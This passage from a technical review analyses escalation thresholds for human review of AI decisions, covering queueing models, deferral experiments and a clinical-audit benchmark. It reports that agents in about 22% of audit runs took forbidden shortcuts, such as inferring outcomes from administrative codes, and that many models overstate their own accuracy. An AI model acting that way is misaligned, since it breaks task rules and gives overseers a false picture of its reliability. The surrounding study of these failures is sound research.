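Wang and Rachev use a single rule that depends on both the backlog and the regime. It is one of the most explicit regime-conditioned rules in the literature. Their moderation system is a mathematical model and a simulation, with no real posts or reviewers.

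### What it costs to lengthen a queue

Waiting times rise slowly while reviewers have time to spare and steeply once they are nearly always busy. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to AI-assisted work. For one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ((1 + v) / 2) × (average review time),

where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. If reviews take ten minutes on average and v is 1, the wait is 10 minutes for a reviewer who is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80%, 90 minutes at 90% and 190 minutes at 95%.

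Because of the v in the formula, a few very long cases can delay all the others. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand, or 51 minutes on average when a person checks an AI draft. But the checker misses some errors, which come back later as long repairs, so v is 1.25 instead of 0.10. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait is 42 minutes with AI drafts and 33 minutes without them. The AI drafts shorten the wait only when tasks arrive less than about 79 minutes apart on average.

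The cost of adding a case depends on how many are already waiting. Suppose reviewers at the loan office finish six applications an hour, one after another, and each application incurs a cost of 1 per hour of waiting. An application that joins an empty queue is finished in ten minutes, at a waiting cost of about 0.17. One that joins behind nine others takes 100 minutes and costs about 1.7. Its cost rises further if more applications arrive, because they have to wait behind it.

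The loan office can add this cost to its original condition. If lengthening the queue by one application costs D, review is worthwhile when a − h > (L + D)/W. With a review cost L of 10 and an error cost W of 100, a D of 5 raises the required improvement from 10 percentage points to 15.

### The rule

In Wang and Rachev's model, cases arrive at random and the classifier gives each one a risk score s between 0 and 1. High scores mean high risk, so a higher review threshold means fewer reviews, the reverse of the loan office's confidence threshold. When a case arrives, the system knows two other things:

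- q, the number of cases waiting or under review
- θ, the current reliability regime, such as normal operation or drift

Automating a case has an expected cost c(s, θ), which rises with the score s and is at least as high in a worse regime θ. Escalating a case has a fixed cost L, and every case in the queue adds to a waiting cost that accumulates by the minute.

Let V(q, θ) be the expected cost of everything that happens from now on, if the system always makes the best choice. Later costs count slightly less than immediate ones. Escalating a case raises the queue from q to q + 1, so the best rule is to escalate when

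c(s, θ) ≥ L + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ).

The difference between the two V terms is D, the cost of lengthening the queue. Wang and Rachev call D the shadow price of capacity, and we call it the "queue price" here. Since c rises with s, the condition reduces to one score threshold for each combination of queue length and regime.

A computer finds V by repeated approximation, starting with V equal to zero everywhere. At each step, it calculates the expected cost up to the next event (an arrival, a finished review or a change of regime) and adds the previous estimate of the cost after that event. It stops when the estimates barely change. The result is a table of thresholds that the system can look up instantly. Because V accounts for changes of regime, the queue price in normal times already reflects the risk that drift will begin before reviewers clear the backlog.

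In the simulation, ten cases arrive per minute, a review costs 2, and each case in the queue costs 0.5 per minute. Automating a case with score s costs 50s² in normal conditions and 100s² under drift, so a case with a score of 0.3 costs 4.5 to automate in normal conditions and 9 under drift. If the queue price is 3, a review costs 5 in total, so the system should automate this case in normal conditions and escalate it under drift.

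With no queue price, the normal threshold is 0.20 (from 50s² = 2) and the drift threshold is 0.14 (from 100s² = 2). The simulated scores average 0.29, and the share of scores at or above a threshold t is (1 − t)⁵(1 + 5t). The table, calculated from this formula, shows how a queue price reduces the number of reviews.

| Queue price | Threshold, normal | Threshold, drift | Reviews per minute, normal | Reviews per minute, drift |
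|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

### Why the threshold rises with the backlog

Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold never falls as the queue grows, a result they call "congestion shedding". When reviewers are idle, the system can send them cases of moderate risk. As the backlog builds, it decides those cases automatically and saves the reviewers for riskier ones, which also slows the queue's growth.

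The proof depends on V being convex in q, meaning that each extra case in the queue adds at least as much cost as the one before. Wang and Rachev support the step for new arrivals partly by remarking that the system chooses the minimum of two convex functions. That isn't enough, because such a minimum need not be convex. For example, q and 4 − q are straight lines and therefore convex, but their minimum at q = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, which rises and then falls.

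The result still holds, because the two options here are closely related: escalating at one queue length leads to the same queue as automating at the next. Let v be a convex estimate of future cost and c the cost of automating the case. The cost after an arrival is

g(q) = the smaller of v(q) + c and v(q + 1) + L.

For g to be convex, g(q) + g(q + 2) must be at least 2g(q + 1). There are three possibilities:

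- **The system automates at both q and q + 2.** The sum is v(q) + v(q + 2) + 2c. Since v is convex, this is at least 2v(q + 1) + 2c, the cost of automating twice at q + 1.
- **It escalates at both.** The same argument applies with every queue one case longer.
- **It escalates at q and automates at q + 2.** The sum is v(q + 1) + L + v(q + 2) + c, which is exactly the cost of automating once and escalating once at q + 1.

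The best choice at q + 1 is at least as good as these, so g is convex. We can ignore the remaining combination, automating at q and escalating at q + 2, because a convex v makes escalation less attractive as the queue grows.

This is a standard lemma in queueing theory. Koole (2010), in *Monotonicity in Markov Reward and Decision Chains*, lists threshold rules among the typical consequences of convexity when service rates are concave. The service rate of Wang and Rachev's five reviewers is concave because each of the first five cases puts another reviewer to work and further cases don't increase the rate.

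*To Defer or Not to Defer?* proves a similar result for a language model that can pass questions to experts through a limited queue. In its main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue, with a 35% chance that an expert finishes a review in any round. If reviews were instant, the model should defer any question it is less than 75% likely to answer correctly. With the queue, the cut-off is at most about 69%, even when nobody is waiting, and it falls as the backlog grows.

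### Why drift can move the threshold either way

Drift has two opposing effects on the review threshold. It makes automated decisions less reliable, which is a reason to review more cases. But if the drift is likely to last, it will also send more cases to reviewers later, which makes adding to the queue now more harmful and is a reason to review fewer.

Wang and Rachev prove that drift lowers the threshold if the smallest increase in automation cost across all scores is at least as large as the largest increase in the queue price across all queue lengths. They call this effect "safety buffering" and consider the condition typical where errors are far worse than delays.

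However, the condition is very hard to meet in the paper's own simulation. A case with a score of zero has an automation cost of zero in either regime, so the smallest increase in automation cost is zero. The condition would therefore hold only if drift never raised the queue price at any queue length, even though the increase in automation cost is meant to outweigh the effect of extra crowding. The condition would be easier to meet if drift added a fixed amount to the automation cost of every case, as when a lender's system becomes equally overconfident about all its applicants.

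The threshold can fall without the full condition, because only the costs near the current threshold matter. With the simulation's costs, the two thresholds are

√((2 + D_normal)/50) and √((2 + D_drift)/100).

Drift therefore lowers the threshold unless it more than doubles the total cost of a review, which is the fee plus the queue price. If drift raises the queue price from 3 to 5, the total rises from 5 to 7 and the threshold falls from 0.32 to 0.26. If drift raises the queue price from 1 to 6, the total rises from 3 to 8 and the threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.28. Wang and Rachev computed lower thresholds under drift.

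The system may accept more risk even when the score threshold falls. In the first example, the highest expected loss among the cases it automates rises from 5 in normal conditions to 7 under drift. An organisation that watches only the threshold would see stricter review and miss the increase in the losses it tolerates on unreviewed cases.

Bartolucci and Vivo's model isolates the crowding effect. A reviewer glances at an AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance exceeds

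(price of reviewer time) / (checking skill × loss from a missed error).

The value placed on reviewer time depends on how much each extra minute of checking delays other tasks. In one example, risky drafts become more common while tasks keep arriving at the same rate. The share of time that reviewers are busy rises from 50% to 62%, the average wait more than doubles, and the error risk at which a draft is checked rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. As a result, reviewers check a draft with a 20% chance of error before the change but not after it.

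The two models describe different changes, so they don't contradict each other. In Wang and Rachev's model, the same score comes to mean a higher loss, so a lower score can justify a review. Bartolucci and Vivo keep the meaning of the reviewer's estimate fixed and change how many drafts are risky. A recession could cause both changes for a lender by making the system's scores less accurate and bringing in more risky applicants. The lender would need to estimate both effects to know which way to move its threshold.

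Kumar, Lewis and Topaloglu (2013), in *Dynamic Service Rate Control for a Single Server Queue*, found a similar difference between the effects of backlog and regime when a manager chooses how fast a server works and the arrival rate switches between regimes. The best speed never falls as the queue grows, but it doesn't always rise with the arrival rate unless the switching process meets an extra condition. For example, the best speed may be lower in a busy period that is about to end than in a quiet one that is about to turn busy.

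### When no threshold is safe

A system can always keep its queue short by automating more, but an organisation may limit the errors it will accept. Wang and Rachev express this limit as a maximum expected error cost per arriving case. In each regime, the limit determines the highest safe threshold, and every case above it must go to a person. Averaging the resulting number of reviews across regimes, weighted by the time spent in each, gives the review workload needed to stay within the limit.

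If this workload is below the reviewers' capacity, at least one rule can stay within the limit and keep the queue finite. If it is above capacity, every rule either exceeds the limit or lets the queue grow indefinitely. Wang and Rachev conclude that the organisation must then hire reviewers or accept fewer cases, because adjusting thresholds will not help.

The limit depends on the team's review capacity, which the paper gets wrong. The simulation has five reviewers who each finish 1.2 cases a minute, for a total of 6, but the paper gives 7.5. Normal periods last 20 minutes on average and drift lasts five, so the system spends a fifth of its time in drift. With no queue price, it would need an average of 6.8 reviews a minute. At 7.5 a minute, the team would fall behind during drift and catch up afterwards, but at 6 it would fall behind even in normal conditions.

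The next table applies the safety limit to the simulation's costs.

| Maximum error cost per case | Highest safe threshold, normal | Highest safe threshold, drift | Reviews per minute, normal | Reviews per minute, drift | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

A safety limit of 0.4 is achievable with a capacity of 7.5 but not with 6. A limit of 0.5 is barely achievable with 6, but reviewers would be busy 99% of the time and waits would be very long. The safety limit covers only errors on automated cases, so it excludes any harm a post does while waiting for a reviewer. If delay is dangerous, an organisation would need more capacity than the theorem requires.

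### The simulation's results

Wang and Rachev compared three rules over 10,000 simulated minutes. One used a fixed threshold, another adjusted the threshold to the queue but always assumed average reliability, and the third adjusted it to both the queue and the regime.

| Rule | Average total cost | Cases in the queue, on average | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
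| Queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Queue and regime | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Most of the saving came from responding to the queue. Knowing the regime as well lowered the cost by only about 3.5%, but it cut severe errors by almost half while making the queue slightly longer. The reduction in severe errors alone might justify paying for drift monitoring, but the paper doesn't define a severe error, so it is hard to say how much the reduction is worth.

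The fixed threshold was also a very weak baseline. A review takes 50 seconds on average, so a queue of 0.22 cases means reviewers saw only about 3% of cases and were idle nearly all the time. That corresponds to a threshold of about 0.64. Wang and Rachev report choosing the fixed threshold by searching for the lowest cost, but a much lower threshold would have cost less. With their stated costs and a capacity of 6, a fixed threshold of 0.27 would cost about 22 a minute, of which 9.2 is for errors, 9.7 for review fees and 3.3 for waiting.

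This is less than the cost of the supposedly optimal rule, which can't be right if all the figures come from the model as described. Even if a reviewer were always free, the best rule would cost about 19 a minute. Adapting to the queue and the regime could therefore save at most about 14% compared with a well-chosen fixed threshold, not the 55% that Wang and Rachev report. The theorems don't depend on the simulation, but the improvement figures in the table are not a sound basis for deciding whether to build such a system.

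The model also makes the problem easier than it is in practice. It assumes the system always knows the current regime, although drift lasts only five minutes on average and real organisations must first detect it. It also assumes reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue. Wang and Rachev leave fatigue to later work.

In this model, drift also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, because a higher score always means a riskier case. Real drift can change the ranking, as suggested by the learned deferral method that kept the wrong retina photographs when noise was added. A lower threshold would then send reviewers more cases, but not necessarily the right ones.

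### Letting the queue set the price

To calculate V, an organisation must know how often cases arrive, how fast reviewers work and how often the regime changes. Lykouris and Weng's rule needs none of these rates to decide which posts to review, and it allows the number of posts and reviewers to vary over time.

The classifier sorts posts into types and keeps or removes each post at once, according to the average harm of its type. A reviewer can later reverse the decision. Let r be the expected loss per period from leaving the automatic decision in place, and ℓ the number of periods for which people will view the post. The system sends the post to review when

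βrℓ ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

If reviewers go home or posts surge, the queue grows and the system becomes more selective about which posts it sends for review, without anyone changing a setting. The constant β controls the balance between unreviewed errors and delay. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest viewing period.

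Suppose there are four types and every post lasts 2,500 periods, so β is 0.01. Posts of one type are equally likely to cause a harm of 0.1 or a benefit of 0.1 per period. Posts of another type have a 0.6 probability of causing a harm of 1 and otherwise bring a benefit of 1, so the system removes them. The expected loss r is 0.05 for the first type and 0.4 for the second. The system would send a post of the first type to review only if no more than one was waiting, and a post of the second type only if no more than ten were.

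A common approach in content moderation sends a post to review if its average harm is close to zero, where keeping and removing it look equally good. This would wrongly prioritize the first type of post over the second. The first type has an average harm of exactly zero, but a mistake on it hardly matters. Mistakes are far more serious on the second type, which has an average harm of 0.2.

Lykouris and Weng also show why reviewing everything can fail. In each period of their example, one post arrives and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review. With no reviews, the platform bears the whole expected loss. The best plan reviews half the posts and halves the loss. If the platform sends every post to review, the queue keeps growing until most posts reach the reviewer too late, and at least two-thirds of the loss remains. Reviewing nothing and reviewing everything both fall short of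 the best plan by an amount that grows in proportion to how long posts last, while the shortfall of Lykouris and Weng's rule grows only with the square root of that time.

### Learning accuracy from reviewed cases alone

So far, we have assumed that the harmfulness of each type of post is known. In practice, the platform must estimate it from reviews, and the review rule determines which posts are reviewed. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which this fails. A platform starts with no information about videos, 95% of which are harmful. Text posts are harder to judge and last much longer, so their queue is always longer and the reviewer always works on it. The reviewer almost certainly never sees a video, so the platform gets no evidence that videos are harmful and leaves them all up.

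The proposed solution is to keep a separate place for one post at a time that the system needs for learning, and to have reviewers handle that post before any others. Learning then takes up only a small part of the reviewers' time.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* solves a similar problem by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy. At each confidence level, its system assumes the language model's accuracy is the lowest figure reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. It therefore defers more questions when it has little evidence, though fewer if the queue is long. A version that used the plain average sometimes did badly because a few lucky early answers led it to stop sending questions at a confidence level for review, so it never got the evidence to correct its estimate.

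Both methods assume that the accuracy they are learning stays the same. Once the pessimistic system has enough evidence to accept answers at a given confidence level even when the queue is empty, it stops reviewing them. If the model then becomes less accurate at that level, no new reviews will reveal the drop. A random audit would, because it keeps checking some of the answers that the system accepts without review.

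## Language models that decide or escalate: accuracy signals and reliability targets

In Wang and Rachev's model, a program outside the classifier compares each score with a threshold. A language model can instead handle the whole decision by answering the case and then choosing whether to act on its answer or pass the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well language models make that choice when the prompt includes their likely accuracy. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI models, kept the threshold outside the model and tested whether it met a required level of accuracy.

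### Predict first, then act or escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's procedure has two turns in one conversation. In the first turn, the model reads a case, explains its reasoning in one sentence and makes a prediction. In the second, it sees its prediction again and chooses whether to act on it or escalate. The four main datasets record human decisions with two possible outcomes:

- hotel bookings that guests either kept or cancelled
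- loan applications that the lender LendingClub either approved or rejected
- Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers labelled as toxic or not
- pairs of films, one of which a user rated more highly

The correct answer in each case is whatever the person decided, so a person who receives an escalated case is correct by definition. The reviewer's error rate h is therefore zero, and the perfect-reviewer threshold of 1 − L/W applies. For loans, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the lender's past decision, whether or not the borrower would have repaid.

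Most prompts also included an accuracy signal from a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a few features. For example, a prompt might include the lender's 91% approval rate for applicants with a credit score above 700. A model that predicts approval for such an applicant should be right 91% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used groups of cases with different percentages to see how the escalation rate changed with accuracy. However, the percentage describes the tree's rule, so it gives the model's own accuracy only if the model follows that rule.

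They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, mostly on 250 cases per condition. All eight were smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026.

### The thresholds that models act on

Without any information about costs, every model escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but at the same accuracy, different models escalated at very different rates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and called the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the implicit threshold. A threshold over 100% means the line stays above 50% even for predictions that are certain to be right.

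The last column below uses the perfect-reviewer rule to show the ratio of error cost to review cost at which the model's threshold would be best.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
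| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

In the loan office, an error costs 100 and a review costs 10, so the best threshold for acting without review, given a perfect reviewer, is a 90% chance of being right. GPT-5-mini would usually act on an application that it had a 60% chance of getting right, at an expected cost of 40. Mixtral 8x7B would send most applications to review even at 99% accuracy. GPT-5-nano comes close to the right threshold, but only by coincidence, since the prompt gave no costs.

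Neither size nor family predicts the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. An office that switched models but kept the same prompt could greatly change the amount of human review without meaning to.

### Inferring a model's estimate of its own accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. For example, if a model escalates 30% of cases both without a signal and when the signal gives an accuracy of 85%, its inferred self-estimate is 85%. This method assumes that a model responds to its own estimate in the same way as to a figure in the prompt, which may not be true.

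The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), where a condition is a group of cases that share a feature, such as a high credit score. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy, 80%, was close to its actual average of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one condition for Wikipedia comments.

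An overconfident model can still escalate often. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, at 97%, but escalated most cases because its implicit threshold for deciding was even higher. An organisation therefore has to measure both a model's self-estimate and its threshold.

### Stating the costs and allowing time to reason

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. The correct decision is then to escalate when the accuracy for that kind of case is below 75% and to act when it is above. They also tested the effect of letting the models reason longer before answering.

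| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B, correct decisions | GPT-5-mini, correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it then escalated less, so its escalation decisions were no better. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and most with both. It may have done better than Qwen3.5-9B with costs alone partly because it reasons a little even at its lowest setting.

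Even the best of these results is poor for such a simple task. The signal gives the accuracy and the prompt gives the cost ratio, so the model only has to work out the 75% threshold and compare the accuracy with it. GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, so their figures are less precise.

### Training a model to use a supplied figure

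Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, almost eliminated these mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the signal, convert it to an error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. For example, an accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of 8 give 0.20 × 8 = 1.6, which is above 1, so the model should escalate.

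After training on three of the datasets with cost ratios from 2 to 50, the model made the right decision in 98% to 100% of cases, even on the film ratings, which were not in the training data, and when the costs were worded differently.

Without the accuracy signal, the share of correct decisions fell to 84.7% for hotel bookings and 84.0% for loans. The model invented an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly.

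Even 84% overstates how well this works, because the average includes some very easy cost ratios. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any invented figure in the usual range leads to escalation, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, at the edge of that range, and only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct.

So a model can learn to apply an accuracy figure, but someone has to supply a sound one. In the experiment, the figure came from thousands of past cases with known answers. The loan office would need a similar record for each kind of application, and a new one after drift.

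### Moving the threshold outside the model

Other experiments support making the comparison outside the model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer a question or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose.

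Wang and colleagues then took each model's stated confidence and applied the best threshold for the penalty themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at high penalties. But every score was still below zero, and a model that declined every question would get zero. Applying the threshold outside the model makes better use of its stated confidence, but doesn't correct overconfidence.

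*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training, to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the prompt's wording. At a stated threshold of 75%, limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that wording, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. An organisation that looked only at the high abstention rate could easily conclude that the models were following the threshold.

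Moon also told the models the probability that an answer was right and asked them whether to give it. They scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). He then tried recalibrating the model's assessment of its answers and applying a threshold outside the model. When he recalibrated on one set of questions and tested on another, this method did worse at the 75% threshold than offering the "I abstain" option. So the recalibration needs data from the cases the system will handle.

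*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sets an external threshold for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. An operator assigns a penalty to each mistake, such as 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. With these penalties, if the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when it is more than about 95% likely to be clear.

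On household instructions, this method had an average cost of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included a prompt that stated the costs. Derner then used the method in two new settings without refitting it. Its cost there was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, but it was never significantly higher.

### Stated confidence as an accuracy signal

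A model's own stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain for an outside threshold, but its quality varies greatly even among newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated. An office that reviewed only answers with stated confidence below 90% would let nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers through without review.

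*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves that, at the best threshold, miscalibration does harm only when the stated and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of it. With a threshold of 90%, reporting 98% does no harm when the true probability is 95%, but it does when the true probability is 82%. A threshold also can't catch an error the model makes with full confidence, because that case looks the same as a safe one.

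On long tasks, it matters when a model estimates its chance of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success before they started command-line tasks. On one benchmark, the predictions were 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the models' success rates fell more than their predictions did, so overconfidence grew by two or three points. A threshold set on easy tasks would therefore be too lenient for hard ones.

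Agents' confidence estimates don't quickly become more accurate once work begins. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks gave an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, the average had fallen to 65%, still far too high. The record of an agent's work may contain better warnings. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

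*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence scores were too high but still helped separate successes from failures. A review rule can therefore use such scores to rank cases, provided someone sets the cut-off using cases with known answers.

### Replaying saved runs

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale AI's procedure for choosing a threshold. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. An organisation first sets a reliability target, the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers together must get right, and doesn't have to put a price on errors. The procedure then looks for the threshold that meets the target at the lowest cost. Because each review costs the same here, that is the threshold with the least review.

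The test used 750 audits of patient records from an earlier benchmark by many of the same researchers. One audit question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must find the relevant measurements, apply the clinical definition and return one of four verdicts: yes, no, too little data, or medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage.

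The correct verdicts also come mostly from models. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three AI systems judged every case with access to detailed criteria written by clinicians. The majority verdict became the reference, and clinicians decided the 11 cases in which each system gave a different verdict. READY also tested two of the three underlying models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

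Each of the 16 systems tested, which combined a model with software for searching the records, worked through every audit once without human help. The decision to escalate comes after the agent has finished, so the choice of threshold can't affect the agent's work. Chatrath and colleagues could therefore save the verdicts and confidence scores and calculate what would have happened at every threshold. Let e be the share of cases that go to review, a the error rate among the verdicts that don't, and h the reviewers' error rate. The overall accuracy is then

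(1 − e)(1 − a) + e(1 − h).

In one run of the procedure, 264 of Claude Sonnet 5's 375 verdicts were above its threshold, and about 221 of those were right. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, they would get about 100 of the 111 verdicts below the threshold right. The total would be about 321 correct verdicts, or 85.6%.

Replay doesn't work when a person can step in partway through a task, because the intervention changes what the agent does next. An organisation would have to run or simulate the agent again under each rule it wanted to compare.

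### Testing the threshold on new cases

A threshold that only just meets the target on one set of cases may do so by luck. READY therefore splits the cases at random into two halves of 375, chooses a threshold on the development half, and tests it unchanged on the held-out half.

Two further precautions make the test harder to pass by chance. On the development half, the threshold must beat the target by five percentage points. On the held-out half, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for accuracy must reach the target. Across 16 systems and 31 targets, 95% of the thresholds passed with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

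At a target of 76%, 15 of the 16 systems passed. GLM-5.2, which needed review for only 10.9% of cases, failed because its estimated accuracy on the held-out half was 76.2% with a lower limit of 72.5%. It would have passed a test on the development half alone. Without review, GLM-5.2 was right on 75.7% of the development cases, but its results by verdict imply that it was right on only about 71.5% of the held-out ones.

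Gemini 3.1 Pro met the target with the required margin only at the threshold that sent every case to review. It used only five confidence values and gave most of its verdicts 100% confidence.

The share of cases needing review also depends on what counts as success. In about 22% of all runs, the agent took a forbidden shortcut, such as inferring an outcome from an administrative code alone. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures even if the verdict was right, the average share across all the targets rose from 53% to 70%.

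### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on the development half (72.8% and 72.5%). To qualify at the 76% target, however, GPT-5.4 needed review for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%. The difference in review rates depends on the target.

| Target | Reviewed, Sonnet 5 | Reviewed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 12.0% | 12.5% (failed the test) |
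| 76% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 41.6% | 59.2% |

Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each system's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the 16 systems, this separation had almost no correlation with accuracy, so ranking systems by accuracy wouldn't show whose confidence best separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

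However, the two systems had similar accuracy only on the development half. The results by verdict imply that on the held-out cases, Sonnet 5 was right about 75% of the time without review and GPT-5.4 about 69%. This gap helps explain why Sonnet 5 was more accurate after review, at 85.6% compared with 82.8%. It can't explain why their thresholds differed, because those were set on the development half.

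Both figures are also far above the 76% target, partly because of the five-point margin and partly because many verdicts share the same confidence value, so a small change in the threshold can send a large block of cases to review. As a result, a model whose confidence ranks its verdicts better can still need more review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the development half, and Qwen's confidence ranked its verdicts better. But at the 76% target Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold produced an accuracy of 87.4%.

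If reviewers had checked a random 29.6% of Sonnet 5's held-out verdicts, with the same 90% accuracy, overall accuracy would have been about 79.6%. Choosing the cases by confidence instead of at random added six percentage points, assuming that reviewers are as accurate on cases where the agent is unsure as on a random sample.

### The assumed reviewer

READY assumes that a reviewer is right 90% of the time, regardless of the case or how many others are waiting. No clinician actually reviewed the escalated cases. Of the 111 verdicts that Sonnet 5's threshold sent to review, about 61 (55%) were already right. The rule's entire benefit comes from the assumed increase from 55% to 90%.

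The benchmark's own checks suggest that 90% may be too high for such cases. Two clinicians independently judged 25 audits and agreed on 80% of them. In a larger sample, a clinician's verdict matched the reference in all 46 cases where the three AI systems had agreed, but in only 18 of the 24 where they had split two to one. Cases that divide AI systems therefore seem to be harder for people too. However, the clinicians worked from the systems' reports instead of searching the records themselves, and the checks measured agreement, not accuracy.

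Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure with other assumptions about the reviewer. These are the results for the same two systems at the 76% target:

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Reviewed, Sonnet 5 | Reviewed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The difference between the systems almost disappears when reviewers are perfect, but grows to 27 percentage points when reviewers are right 80% of the time. An organisation that hasn't measured its reviewers' accuracy wouldn't know whether the difference matters.

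READY also reports the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each chosen threshold would still pass. For the thresholds chosen under the 90% assumption, it is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. The organisation can audit its reviewers to check whether they meet these minimums.

### One threshold for every kind of audit

A READY result applies only to the kinds of cases and system versions in the test. An organisation can recalculate the threshold from the saved runs if it changes its target, but it must collect new runs if it changes the agent. Chatrath and colleagues leave open how to detect a fall in accuracy after deployment and when to repeat the test. An organisation could therefore use the procedure to set a separate threshold for each regime, but not to detect that the regime has changed.

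Chatrath and colleagues also didn't split the results by task type or difficulty. The 25 kinds of audit span 14 medical specialties, and each system used one threshold for all of them. They did split the results by the verdict that the agent gave:

| Agent's verdict | Right, all systems | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 86% | 89% |
| No | 66% | 89% |
| Too little data | 54% | 84% |
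| Medically ambiguous | 34% | 80% |

The agents were equally confident in "yes" and "no" verdicts, although their "no" verdicts were wrong more than twice as often.

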